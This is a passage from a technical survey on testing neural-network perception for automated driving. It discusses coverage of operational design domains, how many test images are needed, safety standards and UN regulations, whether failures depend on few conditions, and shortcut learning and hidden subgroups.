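None of these methods can prove that the list of dimensions is complete. A long period without surprises shows only that any missing conditions are rare or do little harm.

### Why a pass rate is not a failure rate

Under the completeness argument, a single failure is decisive. But every network makes some errors, and Wiesbrock (2026) argues in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* that one misclassification in 10,000 may well be acceptable. A customer then needs to know how often the network will fail on the road. Wiesbrock objects that combinatorial testing cannot provide this rate because it ignores how often each kind of scene occurs.

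One example is a network that tells dogs from cats. It recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs, and the vendor wants to guarantee 90% accuracy in Germany. One tester uses 900 cats and 100 dogs, measures 94% and would accept the network. Another uses 100 cats and 900 dogs, measures 86% and would reject it, although both measurements are correct. Germany has about three dogs for every four cats, so the accuracy there is (3 × 85% + 4 × 95%) ÷ 7, or about 90.7%.

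A covering suite for a driving system can distort the rate in the same way. Suppose a detector misses 1% of pedestrians by day, 5% at twilight and 10% at night. A suite with equal numbers of images for each would show a miss rate of 5.3%. In the large driving dataset mentioned earlier, 84% of the data comes from day, 7% from twilight and 9% from night. If pedestrians appear in those proportions, the detector misses only 2.1% of them. A suite with many rare but easy scenes can instead understate the rate.

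Wiesbrock and Großmann (2024), in *Outline of an Independent Systematic Blackbox Test for ML-based Systems*, looked for this effect with an object detector and COCO, a collection of labelled photographs. They described the photographs using a rudimentary ontology of people, vehicles, outdoor objects and accessories. They selected test sets that covered pairs, triples or combinations of four, and compared them with random samples of the same size. The larger the combinations, the less the test sets resembled the original data. Wiesbrock and Großmann conclude that such testing will never reproduce the quality figures that a developer reports.

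The second experiment used a network that recognises attributes of pedestrians, with a reported accuracy of about 95.5%. Test images spread evenly over the combinations gave a significantly different figure. The result was closer to the reported accuracy when each attribute had a realistic frequency, and closer still when the selection also reflected how attributes depend on each other. Both experiments drew their test images from the developer's own data and compared the results with the accuracy on that data. They therefore show that the choice of images changes the measured rate, but not which choice best predicts performance on a road.

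Wiesbrock is right that a covering suite does not estimate a rate, but it can find conditions under which the network fails. Sahu and Carlan look for test images that expose defects, so they expect measured performance to drop as they add images. It dropped in both of their case studies, one on stop signs and one on railway tracks. The team can learn from a low score on such a suite where the network is weak, but the score is a poor forecast of everyday performance.

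An average over a representative sample can hide a serious weakness. In Wiesbrock's example, a train's detector is allowed to miss a person on the tracks in at most one case in 100 million. It misses people with light skin in one case in 10 billion and people with dark skin in two cases in 100 million. If both groups are equally common, the average just about meets the requirement, although the rate for people with dark skin is twice the limit. Wiesbrock concludes that the limit must apply to each group separately. The same reasoning supports testing rainy nights separately, since a good average over all weather does not help a pedestrian whom the car misses on a rainy night.

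### Using coverage and frequencies together

If a team knows how common each scene class is, it can re-weight the results of a covering suite. It multiplies the failure rate in each class by that class's share of road scenes and adds the products, which is how the rates of 1%, 5% and 10% above became 2.1%. Wiesbrock proposes this re-weighting for existing test sets, including combinatorial ones, and notes that the statistical significance then has to be recalculated.

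However, re-weighting requires test results for every class that matters on the road, and a k-way suite such as the car detector's seven scenes has none for most classes. The team could re-weight by lighting alone, but the other conditions within "night" would still occur in the suite's proportions rather than those of real nights.

The team also has to find out how common each scene class is. Wiesbrock proposes a "probabilistically extended ontology", a model of the ODD that assigns a probability to every class. The modeller states how often each value occurs and how the dimensions depend on each other, for example that summer is warmer than winter, and software computes the class probabilities. Wiesbrock argues that even a rough model is better than none.

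A team that has not yet collected its images can use stratified sampling, which fixes the number of images for each class in advance. Wiesbrock and Großmann recommend Neyman allocation, a standard method for estimating the overall rate as precisely as possible with a given number of tests. The number of images for a class is proportional to

share of the class on the road × √(p(1 − p))

where p is the failure rate in that class. For 1,000 images and the rates and shares above, this gives 664 day images, 121 twilight images and 215 night images, while a purely random sample would contain about 840, 70 and 90. Night gets extra images because its failure rate is both higher and harder to pin down. Wiesbrock and Großmann print the formula without the square root, which would raise the number of night images to 410.

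The failure rates are unknown at first, so they have to be estimated from a small random test. If a class has no failures in this test, Wiesbrock and Großmann set its rate to 1 ÷ (number of tests + 1), because with a zero rate the formula would assign it no images.

Testers can also use frequencies to shorten the list of combinations to cover, though rare but dangerous combinations should stay on it. Sahu and Carlan point out that a coverage program may generate "sunny with snow and a rainbow", so someone should filter the combinations by how likely they are and how hard the images are to obtain. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026), a paper on aviation, similarly allows excluding some combinations or testing them more sparsely if this hardly affects the coverage of safety-relevant conditions.

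### What certainty costs per combination

A detector that fails on 10% of rainy nights has a 90% chance of passing a test with a single rainy night. Wiesbrock therefore drops the premise that all scenes in a class get the same verdict and assumes instead that they all have the same probability of failure (a "uniformity hypothesis"). He admits that dividing classes finely enough to guarantee this is hardly possible with realistic resources.

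A short calculation gives the number of images needed. If the network fails on a share p of the scenes with a given combination, the chance that n independent images of it all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. To have 95% confidence that p is below 1%, a tester needs enough images that a network with a failure rate of exactly 1% would have at most a 5% chance of passing them all:

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

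The tester therefore needs 299 images without a failure.

In the ten-dimension pedestrian model, the two largest dimensions (five street conditions and four times of day) form 20 pairs that each need separate images, so the suite needs at least 20 × 299 = 5,980 images. PICT's suite with one image per pair had 21. Covering triples to the same standard takes at least 60 × 299 = 17,940 images, because the next largest dimension has three values. Lower failure rates cost far more:

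| Failure rate to rule out | Images per combination | Minimum for the 20 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 5,980 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 59,900 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 599,120 |

The images have to be independent and come from the full range of scenes that contain the combination. Making 299 new images for each of PICT's 21 abstract tests would produce 6,279 in total, but icy evenings would appear in only one or two scene classes. The result would then apply to icy evenings with, say, a jogger and no fog, rather than to icy evenings in general. Using a different covering suite each time would add variety, but the 1% figure would then refer to the mix of conditions in those suites, which may differ from the mix on the road.

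The 95% confidence applies to each pair separately, so if a tester makes this claim for hundreds of pairs, some of the claims may well be false. To be 95% confident about all 321 pairs at once, the tester can divide the permitted 5% chance of error by 321, which raises the requirement to 873 images per pair and at least 17,460 in total.

Even a network with a failure rate of 0.1%, a tenth of the 1% limit, has only a 0.25% chance of passing all 5,980 tests. The tester should therefore decide in advance how many failures to allow. If the network fails on at most one of 473 images, the tester can still be 95% confident that its failure rate is below 1%.

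Wiesbrock gives a formula for planning tests that allow some failures. With about 2,000 images per combination, a network that fails 0.5% of the time has an 80% chance of passing, while one that fails 1% of the time has a 5% chance. Testing all 20 pairs this way takes about 40,000 images. Checking a specific failure rate takes more tests than ruling out a high one. Wiesbrock and Großmann calculate that checking a claimed rate of 5%, with a tolerance of half a percentage point, takes at least 9,326 tests in a single class, of which at most 513 may fail. Even that many tests leave a 20% risk of rejecting a true claim and a 20% risk of accepting a false one.

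### What standards and regulators ask for

A developer usually presents test results as part of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for its intended use, with evidence for each step. Coverage is one piece of that evidence. Sahu and Carlan's example of an argument that test data are adequate combines k-way coverage of the ODD with measures of the network's sensitivity to noise and of which patterns of active units the data produce, along with a runtime monitor for whatever remains untested.

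International standards for road vehicles contain parts of the completeness argument. The earlier recommendation to analyse equivalence classes comes from part 6 of ISO 26262, which covers software. ISO/TR 4804, a technical report on the safety of automated driving, presents equivalence classes as a way to avoid excessive testing. In 2021, Cheng and Yan described the report as state-of-the-art guidance but objected that it doesn't define these classes mathematically. A tester who follows either document still has to justify the claim that a network will process the scenes in one class similarly.

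ISO 21448, the standard on hazards that arise without a breakdown, addresses missing dimensions more directly. It distinguishes known from unknown scenarios and requires developers to look for unknown hazardous ones. Sahu and Carlan note that the 2022 edition requires datasets to approximate the real world well but gives no practical guidance on collecting them.

ISO/PAS 8800, on AI in road vehicles, treats the dataset as something to specify and verify. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025) applies this approach to a requirement for 10,000 fully annotated images. Reviewers check that this number is statistically adequate for the ODD, test the dataset with equivalence classes and boundary values, and add simulated scenes with hazardous shadows to fill a gap. By the calculation above, 10,000 images spread fairly evenly across the 20 pairs would be enough to rule out a 1% failure rate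 for each pair. If the images instead followed the road shares used earlier, only about 45 would show snow or ice at night.

Aviation has the same difficulty. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) expects test data to be sufficiently complete and representative across the whole operational design domain (ODD). *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* finds that how to demonstrate completeness "remains undetermined", and *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* states that existing guidance does not specify how to quantify either property.

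*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* sets the procedures and technical specifications for approving the driving systems of fully automated vehicles in the European Union. Its current consolidated version dates from 24 March 2026.

New UN rules explicitly call for coverage. The UN forum for vehicle regulations, WP.29, adopted them on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). They are not yet in force. A notification by the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives the parties to the underlying agreement six months to object to the draft regulation, provisionally numbered 185. Unless more than a fifth object, it will take effect at the end of January 2027.

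Foretellix, which sells coverage software, quotes the relevant clauses in its post *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage*. Manufacturers must explain how they select scenarios "to provide reasonable coverage of the ODD and its boundaries", and must state the method, metrics and targets they use to judge that coverage. Assessors then check whether the results from simulation, test tracks and roads together provide enough coverage to support the safety case. They can reject it if coverage is insufficient, but none of the quoted clauses names k-way coverage or sets a minimum percentage.

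This fits the general approach of the rules. The website GlobalAutoRegs, reporting on WP.29's March session, describes the drafts as relying more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in operation than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a draft meant to help manufacturers and authorities apply the rules consistently, may provide more detail. Meanwhile, a manufacturer can choose 2-way coverage as its metric and 100% as its target, but it will have to convince the assessor that its dimensions are the right ones and that pairs are enough.

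## Do failures depend on only a few conditions at once?

The case for covering only pairs or triples rests mainly on failure records from conventional software. In *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) count how many conditions must occur together to trigger a failure. If a microwave oven's control module fails whenever the power is on "High" and the time is set to 20 minutes, the count is 2, and any suite that covers all pairs exposes the fault. The interaction rule is the expectation that this count is small, and it is the third premise of the completeness argument.

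### What the failure records contain

Kuhn and colleagues analysed 329 error reports from the development of a large NASA system for managing scientific data and compared them with earlier collections of failures. One collection covers 15 years of medical device recalls in the United States. Of the 109 software recalls with enough detail to count the conditions behind the failure, 106 (97%) involved only one or two, and the most complex involved four. In bug reports for the Mozilla browser and the Apache web server, one or two conditions triggered more than 70% of failures, and no failure required more than six. Across all the software they reviewed, most failures required only one condition.

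Testing pairs works less well in other systems. In planning software for NASA's Deep Space 1 probe, tests of all pairs found over 80% of the bugs that kept the planner from finding a correct plan, but only about half of the bugs in its engine and interfaces. Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues (2009) cite investigations in which testing all pairs would have found between 50% and 97% of faults. The maximum number of variables involved in a failure has varied less. NIST's *Our Research Program* puts it at six for all, or nearly all, failures in thousands of reports.

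These counts can err in both directions. When a browser or server report left it unclear whether a condition was necessary, the researchers counted it, which makes some failures look more complex than they were. But 233 of the 342 medical recalls had too little detail to count, and complex failures may well be harder to describe, so the counts may leave out more of them. The records also include only failures that someone has encountered. A fault that requires eight conditions, each met by only one of ten possible values, would appear about once in 100 million random inputs, so it could stay in a product for years without being recorded.

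Kuhn and colleagues suggest covering combinations of four to six conditions, but acknowledge that nobody can know in advance how many conditions must combine to cause a system's failures. They also expect the method to work less well for real-time software whose behaviour depends on the order of events, as it does in most driving systems. NIST nevertheless applies the rule to autonomous vehicles and says that covering all combinations of five to seven conditions can give high assurance. For 20 dimensions with three values each, full 7-way coverage requires at least 3⁷ = 2,187 tests, compared with at least 9 for pairs.

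### Why it holds for ordinary programs

The rule has a plausible cause in the way people write code. Slides by Kuhn and colleagues describe a medical device that failed when its altitude adjustment was set to 0 metres and the flow volume to less than 2.2 litres per minute. In the program, such a fault sits behind a branch that tests these two variables:

altitude_adj == 0 && volume < 2.2

If faulty lines sit inside a branch that checks two conditions, the program runs them whenever both conditions are true, whatever the other settings are. Triggering a fault therefore takes at most as many conditions as the program checks on the way to it. Nested branches raise this number, but programmers seldom make code depend on ten inputs at once, partly because they would struggle to understand it.

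### Does it carry over to a neural network?

Many conditions can each contribute a little to the same failure of a neural network, because every pixel can influence the result and the code has no branch that depends on only a few conditions. Suppose a detector gives a pedestrian a confidence score of 0.9 in an easy scene and reports every pedestrian who scores at least 0.5. Rain, darkness, fog, a dark coat, a dirty lens and a parked car that hides the legs each lower the score by 0.1. Any four of them lower it to 0.5, and a fifth makes the detector miss the pedestrian. Every failure of this detector requires at least five conditions, so it could pass a test suite that covers every combination of four.

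The argument from pixels is weaker than it seems, because the rule applies to conditions in the tester's model, not to individual pixels. Fog is one condition, even though it changes nearly all of the two million pixels in a high-definition image. Many difficulties of vision also come from the relation between two things, such as an object's colour and its background. A white lorry is hard to see against a bright sky but easy to see against dark woodland, and the reverse is true of a dark lorry.

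Gaps in training data are another reason to expect failures to depend on only a few conditions. If a network fails because it saw too few examples of something, that something is often simple to describe, such as snow at night. In the experiment with rotated digits, the network did worse at every angle on images that contained a pair of values absent from the training data.

The two kinds of failure call for different tests. The pedestrian detector above needs no covering array, since a single scene with all six adverse conditions exposes its failure. In the white lorry example, no colour or background is worst on its own, so a tester who does not know which pairs are dangerous has to test every pair. Experiments so far have partly shown which kind of failure is more common in real networks.

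### Steering networks and transformed images

Chandrasekaran, Lei and colleagues take the interaction rule as their hypothesis in *A Combinatorial Approach to Testing Deep Neural Network-based Autonomous Driving Systems*. They tested three networks, Autumn, Chauffeur and Rambo, from a public competition run by the online school Udacity. These networks turn camera images directly into a steering angle, so they do more than perception but less than a complete driving system.

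The researchers started from 19 road images with different steering angles. They used seven transformations (blur, brightness, contrast, rotation, scale, shear and translation), each at ten settings. For each image, they applied every setting alone and kept only those that changed the output of all three networks by at most 0.1, which is 2.5 degrees of steering. They then used the generator ACTS to build test suites that covered all pairs of the remaining settings, usually with about 120 tests per image.

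Many of the combined images shifted the steering by more than the limit of 0.1. In one set of 121 images, Autumn exceeded the limit on 29 and Chauffeur on 95. Rambo was steadier and stayed within the limit on every test for eight of the 19 starting images. Because the filter had removed every setting that was harmful alone, each of these failures required at least two transformations, and testing one transformation at a time would have missed them all.

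The experiment does not show whether two transformations were enough to cause a failure. Each test in such a suite sets every dimension, so an image could have all seven transformations at once. If each shifted the steering by 0.05 in the same direction, each would pass the filter on its own, but together they would shift it by 0.35, even without interacting. To find out how many transformations a failure requires, one would have to remove them from the failing images one by one.

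Chandrasekaran and colleagues also compared the three networks with each other, for cases where the transformed image might call for a different steering angle. Across all the starting images, the networks disagreed by more than 2.5 degrees on 1,732 of 2,046 tests (85%) and by more than 7.5 degrees on 662 (32%). The count at 2.5 degrees includes disagreement that the transformations did not cause, because Rambo and Autumn already differed by 5.3 degrees on the one starting image for which the paper prints their outputs.

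A follow-up by Chandrasekaran, Patel and colleagues, *Evaluation of T-Way Testing of DNNs in Autonomous Driving Systems*, compared the method with DeepTest, an earlier tool that combines image transformations to activate as many units of a network as possible. They drew samples from their pair suites to match the size of DeepTest's and ran both sets on Rambo and Chauffeur. The samples activated more units than DeepTest's for 18 of the 19 starting images on Rambo and for all 19 on Chauffeur, though the margin was small for three of those. The study measured neuron coverage but did not count failures, so it has little bearing on the interaction rule.

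### Emergency braking in a simulator

In *An empirical comparison of combinatorial testing and search-based testing*, Klück, Li and colleagues (2023) tested a whole driving function. They ran two prototypes of an automatic emergency brake, each with its own object detection and brake control, in an industrial simulator. They varied the speeds, positions and types of up to three other vehicles and two pedestrians, but not the weather, lighting or road. Their discussion of the results mentions a radar's field of view, so failures of camera perception may have contributed little to the results.

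The team compared suites that cover pairs and triples against random testing and a genetic algorithm, which starts with random scenarios, keeps the ones that come closest to a crash, and recombines and alters them. Random testing and the genetic algorithm each ran ten times per prototype, with about 1,000 tests per run. The researchers distinguished five types of crash: one with the vehicle in front, and a frontal and a side collision with each of the two pedestrians.

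| Method | Tests | Crashes, prototype 1 | Crash types, prototype 1 | Crashes, prototype 2 | Crash types, prototype 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 978 | 36 | 4 | 77 | 5 |
| Triples | 21,418 | 1,851 | 5 | 1,898 | 5 |
| Random, mean per run | 978 | 39 | 5 over ten runs | 34 | 4 over ten runs |
| Search-based, mean per run | about 1,000 | 198 | 5 over ten runs | 397 | 4 over ten runs |

Only the suite for triples found every crash type in both prototypes, and NIST lists this result among its examples of combinatorial testing for autonomous systems. However, the suite's success in prototype 1 may be due to its size rather than its coverage of triples. It had 21,418 tests, more than twice as many as all ten random runs together. It found the crash with the vehicle in front twice, while the pair suite missed it. The random runs found that crash once in 9,780 tests, and at that rate 21,418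 random tests would also find it about twice. One of the search-based runs found all five crash types with 1,005 tests.

The results from prototype 2 support coverage better. The triple suite produced 286 frontal collisions with the second pedestrian, and even the pair suite produced one, while the random and search-based runs produced none in about 19,000 tests. The number of tests cannot explain this difference. A search that keeps returning to the crashes that are easiest to find can neglect the others. Klück and colleagues observed this in prototype 1, where the genetic algorithm concentrated on the first pedestrian.

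A single crash type can also cover many different faults. The triple suite found 604 frontal collisions with the first pedestrian in prototype 1. These may have one cause or many, and some may require five conditions at once. Klück and colleagues did not work out which conditions triggered each crash. They leave this to future work and call the required k an open question for driving functions.

### Predicting triples from pairs

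*TESTIFAI* (Arif, Botoeva and Hartung, 2026) examines whether pairs of conditions predict what happens under larger combinations in five networks. Four are perception networks that classify or detect things in images, including a detector for street scenes and a classifier for German traffic signs. The fifth compares questions in text. The conditions are transformations of the input, such as blur or contrast, with severity levels from 0 (absent) to 5.

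They start with the case where conditions act independently, so that accuracies multiply. If a network is right 90% of the time under the first condition, 80% under the second and 70% under the third, its expected accuracy is 72% under the first two together and 50.4% under all three. If a tester requires at least 55%, every single condition passes and so does every pair, since the worst pair gives 56%, but the combination of all three fails. By the method used for software faults, this counts as a failure that requires three conditions, even though the conditions do not interact. For a network judged by its accuracy, the number of conditions a failure requires therefore depends partly on where the tester sets the threshold.

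Three transformations give 216 combinations of levels: 1 with no transformation, 15 with one, 75 with two and 125 with three. Arif and colleagues measured accuracy for the first 91 and used the results to train a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, to predict accuracy for the other 125. Over all 216 combinations, more than 90% of the estimates were within 10 percentage points of the true value. The error was larger for the 27 combinations with all three transformations at level 3 or above, where it averaged 10.9 points. They report an overall error of less than 7% for combinations of three and four transformations.

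This is the best evidence so far that testing small combinations of conditions provides most of the information about a perception network, at least for digital transformations of the image. But the evidence concerns averages over a thousand or more images, and an average can be almost exactly predictable even when a few images fail only under three conditions at once. Arif and colleagues also warn that their method can go wrong when larger combinations affect a network in ways that cannot be predicted from single conditions and pairs. They recommend using part of the testing budget for triples if a tester suspects this.

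### Failures that a reduced suite leaves behind

Wan and Wang (2026), in *M3-Test*, looked at individual inputs instead of averages. The four models they studied answer written questions about photographs; none is a car's perception function or a driving system. Each of 1,500 questions came with 20 degraded versions of the image (five kinds of degradation at four levels) and 20 degraded versions of the text, such as typing errors. Combining every image version with every text version gives 400 tests per question. Wan and Wang ran all of them, so they could check what any smaller suite would have missed.

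One analysis of two Qwen models used only the questions that each model answered correctly in the original form and in all 40 versions with only the image or only the text degraded. Fewer than 0.6% of the combined tests on these questions failed. But the failures were spread over many questions, so 29% of the questions for one model and 26% for the other failed at least one of the 400 combined tests. A tester who looked only at the average would think these models handled combined degradations almost perfectly.

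The study then compared ways of choosing 25 of the 400 tests. The covering arrays had four dimensions (the kind and level of image degradation, and the kind and level of text degradation) and covered all pairs of values.

| How the 25 tests were chosen | Share of vulnerable questions found, range over four models |
|---|---|
| At random | 40% to 46% |
| Covering arrays for pairs, average of 64 | 51% to 57% |
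| Strongest degradations first | 61% to 68% |
| Combinations on which other models had failed most | 66% to 80% |

Covering all pairs beat random choice but missed more than 40% of the vulnerable questions. Starting with the strongest degradations beat even the best of the 64 arrays for every model. This is expected if adverse conditions mostly add up, as they did for the pedestrian detector above, but here they did not simply add up. Of the questions that also passed the strongest version of all 25 pairings, 14% for one Qwen model and 11% for the other still failed at some other level. For example, mild blur combined with the second of four levels of character errors changed a correct "black" to "brown", though the model answered the same question correctly under every combination at full strength. Part of the reason is that the levels are separate random edits, so a stronger typing error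 may fall on a less important word.

The number of conditions that failure took depends on how the tester defines the dimensions. If "mild blur" is one value of a single image dimension and the character errors are one value of a single text dimension, the failure took two conditions, and full pair coverage would require all 20 × 20 = 400 tests. In the model with four dimensions, the same failure took up to four conditions, and pair coverage required only 25 tests. The interaction rule can therefore hold for one choice of dimensions and values and fail for another, even with the same network and inputs, so a claim that "pairs are enough" has no definite meaning until the tester has fixed that choice.

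A few of the recorded failures were errors of grading or chance. When Wan and Wang reran the Qwen failures, about 90% recurred. It is unknown whether a detector in a car would show the same pattern, and models that answer questions can also fail because of the text. But the completeness argument is about individual failures rather than averages, and Wan and Wang's experiment is the only one of these that ran every combination and tracked each input across all of them.

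### Can crashes settle it?

Advocates of combinatorial testing also point to accidents. In 2016, a Tesla using Autopilot, its driver assistance system, went under a white trailer that was crossing an intersection, killing the Tesla's driver. NIST describes this as a very rare combination of four factors: a white truck, a brightly lit sky, the truck's height and its angle to the car. Taken at face value, the crash fits the limit of six but suggests that a small k is risky, because a suite that covers all pairs or triples can still miss a particular combination of four. If each of the four dimensions had three values, 21 random scenes would have a 23% chance of including the fatal combination.

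The count of four depends on how the modeller defines the factors. In the ten-dimension box for pedestrians, "contrast with background" is a single dimension, so a modeller who used that dimension here would merge the white truck and the bright sky into "low contrast" and count three factors. Another modeller might add the car's speed, the fact that the driver did not brake, or both, and count five or six.

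Finding out how many conditions the failure depended on would require rerunning the scene with changes. Replacing the white truck with a dark one, then changing the sky, the height and the angle in separate runs, would show which of the four conditions were necessary. For example, if the software failed to brake for any vehicle crossing at a right angle, the angle alone would have been enough. Keeping all four and varying everything else, from the road surface to the distance, would show whether they were sufficient. Software engineers can often do this with a bug because they can run the program again. After a crash, investigators need an accurate simulation and access to the software that was in the car.

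Investigations may group crashes by a single condition instead. In October 2024, the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, opened an inquiry into Tesla's Full Self-Driving after crashes in reduced visibility, caused by such things as sun glare, fog and airborne dust. These crashes don't show that one condition is enough to cause a failure. They share an effect on the image, which glare produces through lighting and fog through particles in the air, and a tester's model may have no dimension for that effect. Low visibility also doesn't trigger a failure in the sense of the interaction rule, which would require the system to fail every time. If most drives through fog end safely, fog raises the risk, and something else, listed in the model or not, determines which drives end in a crash.

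Counts made after the fact are weak evidence that failures depend on only a few conditions. People who explain an accident name the few circumstances that strike them as unusual and stop when the story makes sense, so the number comes out small even if the failure took many conditions. A count backed by reruns would be stronger evidence, but mainly against the rule. If reruns showed that a crash needed four conditions, that would prove that covering triples is not enough for that system. Finding only simpler crashes, however many, would not rule out more complicated failures.

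## When one class of scenes is not one class for the network

The second premise of the completeness argument is that the network gives the same result on every scene in a class. Otherwise one image cannot stand for its class, even if no failure depends on more than two or three conditions. People define the classes using weather scales, road standards and experience, but the network learns from labelled images, and nothing in its training makes it follow the same boundaries.

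### Four mismatches

A network can perform well on a scene class overall but often fail on a subset of it. Suppose a detector finds almost every pedestrian in the rain but misses many who wear long ponchos, which cover their arms and legs. The label "rainy" applies to all these scenes, so a tester who has one good result for rain has no reason to test pedestrians in ponchos separately.

A boundary can also be in the wrong place. Suppose a detector works in rain up to 25 millimetres per hour and fails above that. BSI's band for heavy rain runs from 7.6 to 50 millimetres per hour, so the detector succeeds on an image at 10 and fails on one at 40, although both belong to the same class. This is easier to fix than the poncho problem because the tester already records the rain rate and only has to move the boundary, whereas nobody has labelled the ponchos.

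The network may depend on a learned feature that the test model's dimensions don't cover. If most pedestrians in the training images were on zebra crossings, the stripes may raise the network's confidence score for pedestrians. A test model with dimensions for weather, lighting and road layout can't distinguish people on a crossing from people who step out between parked cars. The weakness then affects every class, because people step out between parked cars in all weathers. If the test images also show pedestrians only on zebra crossings, the network passes the tests in every class.

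In the opposite case, the model separates scenes that the network responds to in the same way. For example, the ten-dimension box for pedestrians has five street conditions. If a detector responded the same way to all of them except dry streets, two values would be enough, and the minimum number of tests needed to cover all pairs would fall from 20 to 12. Keeping all five values would add unnecessary tests but wouldn't hide any failures.

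Ignoring a distinction does harm when the correct answer depends on it. Some German traffic signs, such as the left-curve and right-curve warnings, are mirror images of each other. Developers often mirror training images at random to get more variety. Sielemann, Barner and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Effect of Background on Classification and Feature Importance*, left this step out for their sign classifiers. A network trained with random mirroring would see both signs under both labels and could not learn to tell them apart. A test model with the single value "curve warning" might miss this fault, because one image of a left curve may happen to pass.

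### What a single image can show

Suppose people in ponchos make up 5% of the pedestrians in a rainy class, and the detector misses 40% of them and nobody else. Over the whole class it misses 0.05 × 0.40 = 2% of pedestrians, so a test with one random image has a 98% chance of passing, and ten random images have an 82% chance of all passing. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, the tester needs 149 images, because 0.98¹⁴⁹ is just under 0.05.

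If the tester knew about ponchos and photographed only people wearing them, six images would give the same chance, since 0.6⁶ is about 0.047. Without that knowledge, about seven of the 149 random images would show a poncho, and about three of those would fail. Someone would still have to notice what those three had in common.

### Features that nobody intended

In shortcut learning, a network relies on a cue that predicts the right answer in the training data but not elsewhere. *Shortcut-Resistant CAM Distillation for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2026), which follows the usage of Geirhos and colleagues (2020), links it to networks' tendency to favor simple features and names backgrounds and surface textures as common shortcuts in vision. It also finds that a network can rely more on shortcuts when a class has few training images. The problem can therefore be worse in rare conditions, which a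 covering suite is designed to include.

The background alone can be a strong cue to an object's class. In *Noise or Signal* (2020), networks trained on photographs with the object removed identified the missing object's class in about 40% to 50% of cases, compared with 11% for guessing. Networks trained on ordinary photographs also used the background, and could misclassify an object that appeared in front of a background typical of another class.

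The most carefully controlled driving experiment is by Sielemann and colleagues, who rendered images of 82 German traffic signs in two versions. In one, each sign stood where traffic rules make it likely, so a wildlife warning appeared in the countryside and a warning about children in a town. In the other, the surroundings were random. They trained three types of network on each version, at three levels of variation in camera angle. They then estimated how much each patch of an image contributed to the network's answer using Kernel SHAP, which blanks out many combinations of patches and records how the answer changes.

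In eight of nine comparisons, the networks trained with matching surroundings relied more on the background than those trained with random surroundings, but the differences were small. For one network, the sign itself accounted for 63.3% of the contributions after training with matching surroundings and 65.9% after training with random ones. A second method for measuring contributions found the same difference in seven of nine comparisons.

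The effect on accuracy was smaller still. When the surroundings in the test images were random, one network misclassified 0.25% of the signs after training with matching surroundings and 0.20% after training with random ones. When the test surroundings matched, the error rates were 0.14% and 0.15%, respectively. Sielemann and colleagues conclude that attention to the background is not harmful in itself. Some of it occurs because a network needs to detect where a sign ends to tell whether it is round or triangular. Networks trained on signs of only one shape focused more on the sign. The experiment therefore shows that networks learn unintended cues, but that these cues did little damage in clear weather and with large numbers of training images. The images contained no rain, snow or fog, which make the sign itself harder to see and might increase the influence of the background.

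A combinatorial model can test for such a shortcut if it has one dimension for the sign and another for the surroundings, because a suite that covers all pairs must then include a wildlife warning in a town. But a modeller may well add a constraint that excludes this pair, reasoning that such signs stand in the countryside, and this would remove the test that could expose the shortcut.

Complete driving systems have more opportunities to learn shortcuts. *CausalVAD* (2026), which proposes a way to remove misleading correlations from the driving model VAD, gives the example of a network that recognises a pedestrian by a nearby pushchair instead of by the person's appearance. In planning, if other vehicles in the training data brake mostly at intersections, the model may learn to slow down at intersections whether or not anything is in the way. These examples illustrate the mechanism and are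 not measured failure rates.

*Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026) cites earlier research in which models achieved competitive driving scores when given only the car's own state of motion and its navigation instructions. This is an extreme form of the reliance on speed and route signals that Guan and colleagues warn about, and such a model would score the same in fog and in sunshine. The paper describes shortcut learning as an open problem in end-to-end driving. It says that driving models which also process language may owe their better scores to new shortcuts, and that standard driving metrics can't show whether they do.

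Models that label driving images may have the same weakness. *SpurLens* (2025) compares how well multimodal language models recognise an object when a suspected cue is present and when it is absent. It concludes that current models remain highly susceptible to such cues, though it used everyday photographs rather than road scenes. If a labelling model inferred rain from open umbrellas, it would label a rainy street without pedestrians as dry, and the coverage program would count that image under the wrong weather value.

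### Subsets that an average hides

Hidden stratification occurs when a network's average performance on a class looks good but its performance on a subset of that class is poor. The term comes from medical imaging, where Oakden-Rayner and colleagues (2020) found that the problem caused clinically meaningful failures. One remedy they propose, schema completion, is to list the relevant subsets in advance. Gladisch and colleagues suggest that a model of driving conditions, such as a Zwicky box, can help with this.

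In *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions*, Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues (2025) searched for such subsets automatically. They cropped every sufficiently large pedestrian from a dataset's images and used CLIP, a network that matches images with text, to label each one for age, gender, skin colour, clothing colour and blur. A program then computed the tested network's error rate for every label and every pair of labels, and ranked the subsets by error rate and size.

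The first test of the method used 202,599 portraits of celebrities whose attributes people had already labelled. A widely used classifier recognised a person in 94.4% of the portraits but failed on 69% of the 2,947 that showed women wearing hats. Many of its wrong answers were "artifact", perhaps because it took the hat to be the main object. When CLIP's labels replaced the human ones, the error rate for this subset appeared to be only 38%, because CLIP had wrongly included many portraits in it.

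Gannamaneni and colleagues therefore correct for labelling errors. Let p be the share of "yes" labels that are right and q the share of "no" labels that are right. If the network's error rate is e₁ among images labelled "yes" and e₀ among those labelled "no", the estimated error rate for images that really have the attribute is

(q · e₁ − (1 − p) · e₀) ÷ (p + q − 1)

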